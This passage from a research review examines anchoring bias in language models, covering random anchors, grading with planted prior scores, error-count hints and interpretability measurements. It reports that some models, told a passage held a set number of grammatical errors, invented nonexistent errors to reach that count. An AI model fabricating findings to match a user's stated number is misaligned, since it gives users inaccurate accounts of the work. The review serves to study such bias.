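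The two columns also differ in more than relevance. They use different questions, measures and cut-offs. The comparative anchors lie between half and twice the true value, while 114 is about ten times a pelican's weight in kilograms and 514 is more than 30 times the Eiffel Tower's winter shrinkage in centimetres. A model might ignore 114 because no pelican weighs that much, rather than because the number came from a slot machine.

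Huang and colleagues discard the highest and lowest 15% of answers, which may lower the incidental shares further. If a model copied 114 in ten runs out of 100 and answered normally in the others, this would remove all ten copies.

### The same number from two sources

Jhang ran a cleaner experiment, keeping the question and the number the same and changing only the number's stated source. It used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. Jhang considers AnchorBench the most relevant earlier work. This benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026) separates plausible from irrelevant anchors in several kinds of prompt.

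Jhang set the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". SynAnchors never combines a random number with a comparison, so it can't show whether a model still discounts a number for being random when it has to consider that number as a possible answer.

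To put questions with very different answers on one scale, Jhang used a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

This version compares ratios instead of differences. For the avocado question, with a true value of 6.9, the anchors would be 10.35 and 4.6, a ratio of 2.25. Estimates of 7.5 and 6.5 would give ln(7.5 ÷ 6.5) ÷ ln(2.25), or 0.18, close to the ordinary index of 0.17. The two versions give very different results when a model's own estimate is far from the truth. If it answers 55 after the high anchor and 50 after the low one, the log index is 0.12, but the ordinary index is 0.87 even though the estimates differ by only 10%.

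Jhang then subtracted the index for random numbers from the index for reliable ones. A model that weighs a number by its source should have a positive difference. A difference of zero could mean that the model doesn't take the source into account, or that it can answer correctly without using either number.

When the models gave a single estimate, anchors labelled random had small average effects on two models from late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The average index was also small for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.039, but it was 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran without written reasoning. Its estimates differed nearly as much as the anchors did, even though the anchors were labelled random.

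The evidence account does not easily explain this last figure. In the formula for combining a prior with a report, a weight of 0.946 on the anchor means that the standard deviation of the model's prior is about four times that of the report. Qwen3-8B would have to treat a randomly generated number as far more reliable than its own knowledge. Its index is also so close to 1, which means full adoption of the anchor, that a reliable source could hardly have a larger effect. The small effects in the other models fit the evidence account better but don't require it, because a model that can answer the question without the anchor can ignore a random number without taking its source into account.

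### What a non-significant test leaves open

Jhang published the planned statistical tests on October 22, 2026, before collecting the main data. The four anchoring tests checked whether random numbers shift single estimates, whether the "reliable" label increases the shift, and whether a different answer format changes either result. Jhang also set 0.10 as the smallest meaningful change in the index.

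Jhang did not run these tests on every model. In a trial run on ten other questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both a low and a high reasoning setting) answered too many correctly, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive only. Qwen3-8B also served only as a descriptive benchmark. The most striking contrast, between an index near 0.95 and indexes near zero, therefore comes from averages, not a planned test.

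Jhang tested the effect of random numbers on single estimates from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and neither result was significant. Jhang warns against reading these results as evidence of equivalence, because the data are compatible with no effect but may also be compatible with an effect. Suppose a model's average index is 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.11. The interval includes 0, so the result is not significant, but it also includes 0.10, the size Jhang had decided would matter. To show that random numbers have a negligible effect, the whole interval would have to lie below 0.10.

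An average index of 0.04 could also arise if a model fully adopted the anchor on two of 50 questions and was unaffected on the rest. Bose's findings give some reason to suspect this of gpt-oss-120b. Anchors don't affect its answers about facts it has learned, but it nearly repeats them for invented quantities (an index of 0.90 to 1.01), so its average on any set of questions depends on how many of the answers it has learned. Naming the task as an anchoring test slightly raised the index for invented quantities.

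### Asking for five estimates

In the alternative answer format in Jhang's experiment, the model gives five estimates with weights that must add up to 1, and a program computes the weighted average. In one recorded example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely it is that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It listed 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, and the weighted average was 1.925%. When asked for a single figure in a separate run, it answered 2%.

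With random anchors, the format had opposite effects on two models. The average index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. These are again descriptive averages, but they show that listing several estimates doesn't reliably reduce anchoring.

The opposite results could have a common cause. A model that would otherwise repeat the anchor has to write other numbers when asked for five estimates, which reduces the anchor's weight in the average. A model that would otherwise ignore the anchor has four more places to fill and may use the anchor for one of them. If such a model would answer 100 without an anchor and gives the anchor a weight of 0.2, its weighted average is 110 after an anchor of 150 and 93.3 after an anchor of 66.7. The log index is then about 0.20, nearly the same as the figure for gpt-oss-120b, although other lists could also produce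 it. Checking how often the anchor appears among the five estimates would show whether this happens.

Jhang's later experiments support the idea that the format works by changing which numbers a model writes, though they used probability problems instead of anchors. Asking four models, including Qwen3-8B, for weights raised two measures of error and one of inconsistency by 2 to 4 percentage points. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the three measures by less than 0.1 points, so the estimates themselves must have been different when the prompt asked for weights.

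A small pilot suggests that the answer scale may matter too. When GPT-4o-mini gave five estimates between 0 and 100, high and low irrelevant anchors produced answers 3.27 percentage points apart. On a scale from 0 to 13, the gap was equivalent to 0.87 percentage points. This may be because a number from the prompt is harder to reuse on an unfamiliar scale, as the copying account would predict. However, each condition had only four problems.

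### Dice before a sentencing decision

Changing a number's description changes the wording of the prompt as well as the number's relevance. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) instead kept every word the same and changed only the number. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options rather than writing text. They adapted an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006), in which legal professionals threw two dice before deciding on a sentence.

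Each prompt first gave Jev the total from someone's roll of two dice, then described a shoplifting case. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12 and used the probability-weighted average as the sentence. The table compares results for the two totals that also appeared in the human experiment.

| | Sentence after 3 | Sentence after 9 | Difference | Anchoring index (from means) |
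|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals | 5.28 months | 7.81 months | 2.53 months | 0.42 |
| Jev | 6.25 months | 6.55 months | 0.30 months | 0.05 |

The effect on Jev is about an eighth of the effect on the professionals, but sampling error doesn't explain it, since the confidence interval runs only from 0.29 to 0.32 months. The surrounding words can't explain it either, because they were identical. A dice total has no bearing on a theft, so a model that used only relevant evidence would have shown no difference.

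Across the full set of totals, however, the average sentence fell as the total went from 2 to 4, and generally rose only from 5 upwards. Jev gave 6.34 months after a total of 2, more than after a total of 3. If it had always moved a fixed share of the way towards the number, its shortest sentence would have followed the lowest total. Imperatrice and colleagues did not include a prompt without dice, so it is also unclear which totals raised the sentence and which lowered it.

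Jev's confidence scores were very low for this case. The score, which is 0 when every option is equally likely, never averaged more than 17.6% and fell to 0.8% after a total of 12. All 5,500 responses concern the same theft, so the narrow interval describes Jev's responses to this one prompt and may not hold for a case with a more obvious sentence.

### Earlier scores shown to a model that grades texts

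Outside experiments, numbers in a prompt are rarely as clearly irrelevant as a dice roll. Companies use language models to grade the output of other models, and a score from one round of grading can remain in the prompt for the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such a score affects later grading. Eight models graded the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

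The basic prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. A second version added that the text was a revision. A third also included an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

Average grades were lower with the third prompt than with the first in all eight models, though for Llama-3.1-8B the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The largest drops were 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The drop alone doesn't show that the models were irrational, because they couldn't have known that the scores were random, and a failing grade from an earlier judge is a sensible reason to doubt a text.

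If the models were using the score as evidence, however, a prior score of 1 should lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing. The average grade was 5.00 with the basic prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included a prior score. The size of the prior score made almost no difference. Whether it was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9, the model's preferred first digit changed from 5 to 4. A pull towards the number would have been stronger after 1, and copying would have made 1, 2 or 3 more likely. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to the presence of an earlier failing grade, whatever the grade was.

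The number did matter when the same model graded a summary. Each additional point of prior score raised the grade by about 0.27 points, equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27. A warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details reduced this slope to roughly zero. However, the extra information still lowered grades overall, by 0.46 points compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking the model to assess each criterion step by step made both effects larger, with a slope of 0.51 and a drop of 0.63 points.

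These detailed results come from one model and one text each. Kapetanovic and colleagues also point out that the third prompt not only adds a score to the second but also adds an attempt number and changes the layout. They suggest testing a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in the same position. If grades fell just as much, the drop could not be a response to the earlier judge's opinion.

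Another part of the study used labels instead of anchor numbers. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories, including compliant and prohibited. Among messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. For messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a false label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. These categories have no distances between them, so neither gradual adjustment along a scale nor distortion of a scale easily explains the result. Copying the label or trusting it would explain the result equally well.

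### A number that works as an instruction

In proofreading, a suggested number can have a much larger effect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. The prompt included a specific error count for the passage and an instruction to list the errors. The count was two too high in one version and two too low in another.

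The error counts stated in these versions differ by four. The GPT and Claude models' reported counts differed by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, or 82% to 94% of that gap, while those of two Gemini models differed by only 0.1 to 0.2. A separate prompt said that the passage contained errors but didn't say how many, and it changed the average count by less than one error in every model. The large shifts therefore depended on the stated number and not on the suggestion that the passage contained errors.

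A hint that overstated the number of errors could still lower the model's count. Without a hint, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many on average. When the prompt overstated the true number by two, it reported the stated number every time, which lowered its average count by about five.

The GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated number exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers, sometimes by inventing errors. Without a hint, GPT-4o found one real error in a passage. When told there were six, it listed the same error and five false ones, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A model that weighed the stated number against its own reading of the passage, or adjusted away from the stated number, should often have reported a number in between.

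A model that repeats the user's number exactly could equally be copying it or obeying it, because a user who says that a passage contains exactly six errors is making a claim about the answer and, in effect, setting a target. Yang notes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. The experiment also can't show that the Gemini models resist anchors. They reported two to three errors too few whatever the prompt said, and this tendency may have limited their response. Presenting the six as a page number would show how much of the effect remains when the number is unrelated to the error count.

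Stakes can also make anchoring hard to identify. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered estimation questions at a high reasoning setting, with a bet about a donation that depended on whether the answer fell below a threshold. On a question about crochet, when a low answer was the good outcome, its answers were usually much higher with a high threshold than with a low one. The paper describes this as strong anchoring. But a model that favours the good outcome has to answer lower when the threshold is lower, so the bet could produce the same gap without any anchoring. Repeating the questions with the same thresholds and nothing at stake would distinguish the effect of the number from the effect of the bet.

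## Whether the model's own knowledge protects it

A slot machine's number may leave a model's estimate unaffected because the model identified the number as irrelevant, or because its knowledge of the answer is too strong for any number to shift the estimate. That knowledge could mean accuracy or only confidence, so Owusu and Feldman measured the two separately to find out which one predicts resistance to an anchor.

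### Being sure and being right

Owusu and Feldman tested six models, which were the base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. They used 50 questions with nine candidate answers each. For each model and question, they compared a plain prompt with one containing a low anchor and one containing a high anchor, making 600 comparisons in total.

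They defined certainty as the probability a model gave its most likely answer before the prompt included an anchor. They measured accuracy as the gap between the model's expected value and the true value, divided by the true value. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to 70 as Gandhi's age at death and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight candidates. Its certainty is 0.9, but its expected value is 70.3, nearly eight years too low.

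When a model's certainty was one standard deviation higher, the anchor moved 0.037 less probability from some answers to others. The figure was 0.052 in a second analysis, which gave each question and each model its own baseline. After controlling for certainty, accuracy had no significant relationship with the size of the shift (p = 0.48 and 0.74). A confidently wrong model therefore seemed to shift about as much as a confidently right one. The main findings held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

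The result for accuracy is less reliable than the result for certainty, because the list of candidates affects the accuracy score. A model that has no information about Gandhi and gives all nine ages the same probability has an expected value of 73. This is only five years too low, so the model scores as more accurate than the one that favours 70. No model can miss by more than 14 years on this question, since the list runs from 64 to 79. The accuracy score could therefore hide a real benefit of being right.

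Adjustment, copying and the evidence account all predict that a confident model will resist an anchor even if its own answer is wrong, so these results don't help to choose between them. Selective accessibility makes no clear prediction here, because a model can have learned many facts about a quantity and still lack confidence in its value.

### Differences between training stages

The link between certainty and resistance was much stronger in the models with further training than in the base models. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with 0.084 less movement in the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 less in the distilled ones. In the base models the reduction was 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero.

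Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models do have such a link, but that combining the models hides it because their confidence scales differ. As support, they run a separate regression for each model and find that certainty predicts resistance in the base Llama about as strongly as in the instruction-tuned one. But as the paper describes them, those regressions give every question its own baseline. A model has only one certainty value per question, which applies to both anchors, so the baselines absorb every difference in certainty. The separate regressions therefore can't show whether certainty matters within a model, and the combined analysis is better evidence.

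The direction of the shifts raises a further doubt. The table shows how often the expected value moved towards the anchor.

| Model | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen, base | 92% | 96% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% |
| Llama, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, distilled | 74% | 90% |

After a low anchor, the instruction-tuned models shifted in the expected direction on only 25 of 50 questions (Qwen) and 32 of 50 (Llama). The regressions count shifts in either direction as susceptibility, because total variation distance has no sign. Owusu and Feldman found a correlation of 0.63 between this distance and the change in expected value, but they ignored the sign of that change too.

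The evidence that certainty protects a model is thus strongest in the instruction-tuned models, where it is least clear that the shifts are anchoring. Certainty may protect these models against any disturbance, including the odd sentence about a slot machine that the plain prompt lacked. In a later study by the same group, Owusu and colleagues kept that sentence in the control prompt and replaced only the number with a string of Xs. Compared with that control, answers moved towards low anchors on 92% of questions in the instruction-tuned Llama model and 75% in the Qwen model, although the task had also changed to multiple choice. Repeating the original regressions with the signed shift would show how much of the protection is specific to anchoring.

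### How a constant push can look like resistance

Even if every shift were towards the anchor, the link between certainty and smaller shifts would not show that confident models have a special mechanism for resisting anchors. Suppose a model has two possible answers, its original most likely answer and the anchor, and seeing the anchor always adds 1 to the anchor's logit. A confident model would still shift less, because the anchor starts with a much lower probability.

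| Favourite's lead in logits | Favourite's probability before | Anchor's probability before | Anchor's probability after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 0.0042 |

The push multiplies the anchor's odds by 2.72 in every row, but the anchor's probability rises about eight times as much when the two answers start level as when the anchor starts 4 behind. With only two answers, total variation distance equals this rise in probability, so it would make the confident model look resistant.

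A constant push on the anchor's logit could also explain why Owusu and Feldman report that anchors had the most influence at medium certainty rather than low certainty. If all nine candidates are equally likely, adding 1 to the anchor's logit raises its probability from 0.11 to 0.25. If the favourite has a probability of 0.5 and the anchor has 0.3, the same push raises the anchor to 0.54, a larger increase.

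The anchor's starting probability also matters for another of their findings. High anchors moved more probability than low ones at nearly every level of certainty, significantly so in four of the six models. Owusu and Feldman suggest that models may be more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upwards. But on the Gandhi question, the high anchor of 79 is next to the true age of 78, while the low anchor of 64 is far below it. A model with a rough idea of the answer might start with a probability of 0.20 for 79 and 0.02 for 64. A push of 1 would raise the first to 0.40 and the second only to 0.05. The regressions control for certainty and accuracy, but not for the anchor's starting probability.

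Measuring the push in logits avoids this problem. When Owusu and colleagues did this in their multiple-choice study, the average push was larger for high anchors than for low ones in all four models, and larger in the instruction-tuned versions than in the base ones. Starting probabilities are therefore unlikely to fully explain the asymmetry. The larger push after instruction tuning could also explain the steeper link with certainty. If the push were 3 instead of 1, the anchor's probability would rise by 0.45 when the answers start level, but still by only 0.045 when the anchor starts 6 behind.

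### Telling a constant push from real protection

Researchers need the log-odds of the anchor against the model's top answer, before and after the anchor appears, to separate the two readings. These log-odds are the anchor's logit minus the top answer's, so an anchor whose logit starts 4 lower has log-odds of −4. Researchers can then plot the later values against the earlier ones over many questions and fit a line, whose slope shows whether confident answers have extra protection beyond their initial lead.

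- A slope of 1 means that the push is the same at every level of confidence.
- A slope above 1 means that confident answers are better protected. With a slope of 1.2 and a push of 1 for answers that start level, an anchor 4 behind would end 3.8 behind, so it would gain only 0.2.
- A slope below 1 means that the model gives up part of its existing preference. With a slope of 0.4 and the same push, an anchor 4 behind would end only 0.6 behind.

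Owusu and Feldman's data already include each candidate's probability under every prompt, so a version of this test would require no new experiments.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this slope for numbers offered as answers. They gave nine open models arithmetic problems with a proposed result from either a tool, such as a calculator, or the user. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.65. All nine models still favoured the answers they had initially found more likely, but they discounted these earlier preferences and gave the stronger ones no extra protection.

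Bayes' rule and a simple copying head both add a constant to the log-odds, so a slope of 1 would have fitted both the evidence account and copying. The measured slopes were below 1 and fit neither account in this simple form. They also varied with the source, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 when the number came from the user and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. If the model followed Bayes' rule, the source would change the size of the push, but the slope would stay at 1.

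Knowledge gave these models limited protection in other ways too. On problems they otherwise solved 76% of the time, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one cut their success rate to 22%. They were also especially likely to adopt wrong answers that they already tended to give. Gemma-4-31B, for example, adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for other, similar wrong answers.

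In logic problems, models could correctly reject a proposed solution when asked to check it, then adopt the same solution 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. A model's stated judgment of an answer is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist that answer. But a calculator's result is supposed to be relevant to the sum, so an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, may produce a different slope.

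*ClashEval*, an earlier experiment, found a similar dependence on confidence when models read a passage in which the researchers had altered the answer. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of a model's first answer, the model adopted the passage's answer 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the model and the subject. Models also adopted altered values less often when those values were further from the truth.

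One example is the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference used in the study. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the passage gave 3 mg, 12 mg or 300 mg. Distance from its own answer can't fully explain this, because 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is. A Bayesian average of its own answer and the passage's figure would have fallen between 20 and 45, and adjustment from 45 should have moved the answer away from 45 unless that figure already seemed plausible.

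### Familiar facts and invented quantities

Bose tested gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions and on questions with the same structure about invented commodities, whose answers the model could not have learned. Bose also varied whether the prompt identified the task as an anchoring study, and whether it gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. Each of the twelve combinations had 150 to 160 usable answers.

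The median anchoring index was 0.000 on the familiar questions in all six combinations, and ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 on the invented ones. What the model knew had a far larger effect than either the label or the personality.

Bose offers two explanations. The model may adopt the anchor mechanically whenever it has no answer of its own, which would fit the small effect of the label. Or using the anchor may be reasonable, because the prompt contains no other figure for the invented quantity.

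The model did not always adopt the anchor mechanically. In 3% to 4% of the invented cases, the anchor was implausibly small and the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. Even an invented commodity comes with some clues about scale, such as the unit or the kind of product, and the model evidently used them to reject those anchors. This resembles GPT-4o's rejection of 300 mg, and it suggests that rough information about scale can protect a model even when it has no specific knowledge.

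Even with a median of zero for familiar facts, nearly half of the answers could have shifted, and Bose does not report how many did. The results also come from one model, and Bose cautions that each kind of content was tested with a single fixed scenario instead of several independent ones.

Selective accessibility is the account that least easily explains the result for invented quantities, because the model has no stored facts about them. The model could draw on facts about similar real products, but it is hard to see why these would bring its estimates almost exactly to the anchor. The other three accounts explain the result more easily. A model that adjusts from the anchor would stay close to it if it seemed plausible. A model that copies the number would have no other strong candidate to produce instead. A model that treats the anchor as evidence, as a Bayesian would, would have no knowledge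 of its own to weigh against it.

### People with partial knowledge

Bose contrasts the model's two extremes with a human index of about 0.49, taken from Jacowitz and Kahneman, and argues that the model lacks the middle range in which people rely partly on an anchor and partly on what they know. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment, the estimates of 103 students shifted towards the anchors on all 15 questions, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment for language models.

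This comparison can't show that the model lacks a middle range. The students had some knowledge of most of the quantities but rarely knew the exact figure. Bose tested the model only on well-known facts and made-up things. People might also score near 0 when asked how many days there are in a week, and near 1 when asked about a commodity that doesn't exist. A fair comparison would use questions on which the model's unaided answers are roughly right but vary from run to run.

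In people, anchoring weakens gradually as knowledge increases. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, found that participants from the United States and India tended to be less anchored on questions about their own country than about the other. In another of their studies, teaching people relevant information reduced the effect. That experiment is stronger evidence that knowledge itself protects people, because those who already know more about a subject may also differ in other ways.

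### The missing experiment

Bose says that separating bias from rational use of the anchor would require questions that vary in how much the model knows about them, and has not yet run such a test. One way to grade real questions is by how often their subjects appear in training data. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* links this kind of familiarity to a susceptibility score, which measures how far context can move a model from its original answers. Familiarity would be a better basis for choosing questions than susceptibility, because it would be circular to use the model's resistance to context to predict its resistance to an anchor.

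Researchers could also control what a model knows by training it on facts about invented products. The training texts might all put one product's annual harvest between 48 and 52 tonnes, but give figures for another anywhere between 20 and 80. The researchers would then give the model anchors of 10 and 100, described either as random or as coming from a reliable source.

The accounts make different predictions for this experiment. If the model adjusts until it reaches a plausible value, its estimates should be near the edges of the range it has learned, at about 48 and 52 for the first product and 20 and 80 for the second, giving anchoring indexes of about 0.04 and 0.67. If it weighs the anchor as evidence, the index should again be larger for the second product, but only when the source is reliable. The index should be 0 for both products when the model treats the anchors as random. If the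 model copies the anchor, some answers should be exactly 10 or 100, more often for the second product, and labeling the anchor as random should make little difference.

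## What happens inside the model

A constant increase in the anchor's logit, a Bayesian update, and an adjustment away from the anchor that stops too soon can all lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers need to look at how the model reaches that answer. Some measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output, while others change the model's internal states and observe how the output responds.

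### Which part of the prompt has influence

Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's contribution in prompts modelled on the wheel-of-fortune question. Each prompt has four fields: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a comparative question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor, which appears both after the scene and in the comparative question. A program removed the fields in every possible combination, giving 16 versions of each prompt, and computed the log-probability of each answer from "0%" to "100%" for every version.

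Eight of the 16 versions lack the anchor, and each of these has a counterpart that differs only in including it. The average difference across the eight pairs is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure that comes from the study of voting power:

Banzhaf value = average over the 8 pairs of [log P(answer, with anchor) − log P(answer, without anchor)].

Suppose adding 65 raises the log-probability of "60%" by 2 in four pairs and by 0.5 in the other four. The Banzhaf value for that answer is the average, 1.25, which corresponds to multiplying its probability by about 3.5.

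Valencia-Clavijo averaged these values over all 101 answers, then subtracted the low-anchor average from the high-anchor average. The main results cover six models with at most 7 billion parameters and ten prompts, each with anchors 55 apart. The table compares these differences with the change in the expected answer.

| Model | Average rise in expected answer from low to high anchor | Prompts on which the expected answer rose | Prompts on which the average Banzhaf value rose |
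|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 points | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 points | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 points | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 points | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 points | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 points | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two measures often give conflicting results. GPT-Neo's expected answer followed the anchor on every prompt, but its average Banzhaf value was lower for the high anchor on eight of the ten. In Gemma, the Banzhaf value barely changed on the prompt where the expected answer rose most (35.7 points).

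The average change in log-probability across all the answers doesn't show whether the model's estimate moved up or down. Suppose a high anchor raises the log-probability of "80%" by 1, lowers that of "20%" by 1 and leaves "50%" unchanged. The expected answer rises, but the average change is 0. If the anchor raised all three by 1, the average change would be 1 and the expected answer would stay the same. A higher average may mean only that the model has become more likely to write a percentage of some kind.

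Valencia-Clavijo also combines both measures with significance tests into a single sensitivity score. Phi-2 ranks second of the six models on this score, although the anchors shifted its expected answer least. Falcon ranks fifth, although its average shift was nearly four times as large as Phi-2's. The shift in the expected answer is the better measure of how strongly these models were anchored.

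Another problem is that most of the 16 versions read oddly. If the program removes the anchor but keeps the comparative question, the question breaks off after "higher or lower than". Putting the number back then both completes the sentence and supplies an anchor. Only one of the eight pairs includes the full prompt.

In an earlier study, *CBEval*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) applied a similar measure, the Shapley value, to single words. The Shapley value also averages over combinations, but gives them different weights depending on their size. The researchers asked a model to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar, mentioned that a friend had guessed 750, and offered the options 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. The model chose 800, and 750 contributed more to that choice than anything else in the prompt except the option 800 itself.

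Shaikh and colleagues calculate such scores from prompts and outputs alone, though they liken them to a map of the model's attention. The number 750 could rank just as high whether the model copied it, adjusted from it or took it as the friend's honest opinion. Valencia-Clavijo likewise states that the Banzhaf values measure influence and do not establish a mechanism.

### Tracing the anchor by activation patching

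Activation patching goes further by copying internal states from one run of a model into another. Huang and colleagues used a version with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the whole prompt, including the anchor, and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial states of selected tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question, so that the model can no longer read them properly.
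3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer.

If the restored state brings the output closer to that of the clean run, it carried something that the output depends on. Huang and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge:

score = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored).

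For example, if the noise produces a divergence of 0.8 and restoring the anchor's state at layer 5 reduces it to 0.3, that state scores 0.5.

Researchers traced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six comparative and four incidental questions, chosen at random from those on which models had shown anchoring. In the attention part of the comparative questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" clearly affected the output, but not much more than the subject of the final question. In the feed-forward part, they affected it less than the subject did. All these effects faded before the middle of the model's 32 layers. Incidental anchors also had less effect than the question's subject and rarely mattered in later layers.

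Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the early layers, where models combine tokens into larger units of meaning. But their tracing may show when information leaves the anchor's position rather than when it changes the answer. Once attention has carried the anchor to later positions, changing the state at its original position makes little difference, even if the model has not yet formed its estimate. Later processing should appear at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, but they include those tokens only in averages.

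Restoring the model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect on its estimate. But the anchor was still noisy in this test, so the model had the reply without the number it referred to. The result therefore doesn't rule out the idea that models shift their estimates to stay consistent with their replies.

### Why a change in output is not the same as anchoring

The score used in the tracing, like relative error and total variation distance, does not measure the direction of a shift. Suppose the prompt contains the anchor 114, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to pelican weights of 10, 15 and 20 kg.

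| Run | 10 kg | 15 kg | 20 kg | Average | Divergence from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with the anchor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 15 kg | 0 |
| Corrupted, case A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 14 kg | 0.10 |
| Corrupted, case B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16 kg | 0.10 |

The noise lowers the estimate in case A, as removing a pull towards 114 should, and raises it in case B. A state that fully restored the clean output would score 0.10 in both cases.

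Noise also removes more than the anchor's size. Noise on 114 may hide the fact that the sentence contained a number, and noise on "pelican" hides what the model has to estimate. So it is no surprise that the subject matters more than the anchor, and the comparison is little help in measuring how strong the anchoring is. Swapping states between a high-anchor prompt and a low-anchor prompt would be more informative, since both prompts are intact and differ only in the number.

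According to the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang and Nanda showed that different patching metrics and methods can lead to different interpretations of the same model. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* points out that patching usually overwrites earlier information, which makes it poorly suited to detecting whether a model uses several redundant routes. If an anchor affected the answer through two routes, restoring either one alone could make that route look sufficient.

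### A measure with a direction

Owusu and colleagues avoid the problem with noise by using readable control prompts, which differ from the anchored ones only in replacing the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. One of the 100 questions has a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. Its nine lettered options include these three values and others in the same range.

When answer options are lettered, a model may prefer a letter regardless of the answer it stands for. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao searched GPT-2 models for the MLPs and attention heads that make them favour option A. Owusu and colleagues reduce the influence of such preferences by changing the order of the options. Their internal analysis used four orders per question, which gave 400 pairs of prompts for each anchor direction.

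Their measure, m, compares two letters at the point where the model gives its answer:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option.

If m falls from 5 in the control prompt to 3 in the anchored prompt, the anchor's option has gained 2 logits relative to the correct option. The average fall ranged from 0.12 for low anchors in the base Llama model to 7.10 for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Qwen model. In the base Qwen model, high anchors lowered m by 2.29, which multiplies the odds of the anchor's option against the correct one by about 10.

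However, m can also fall when the correct option loses support and the anchor's option gains none. Owusu and colleagues therefore checked whether questions with a larger fall in m also showed a larger shift in expected value towards the anchor. For high anchors, the correlation was 0.75 in the base Llama model but only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned version. So the parts of the instruction-tuned model that account for m may account for little of how far high anchors move its estimates.

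### Finding the connections that carry the anchor

A large model has too many connections for researchers to patch each one separately. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every patch from a few runs. It multiplies the change in a component's output between two runs by the gradient, which is how strongly m responds to a small change in that output. If the output changes by 0.4 and m rises by 2 for each unit of change, the estimated effect is 0.8.
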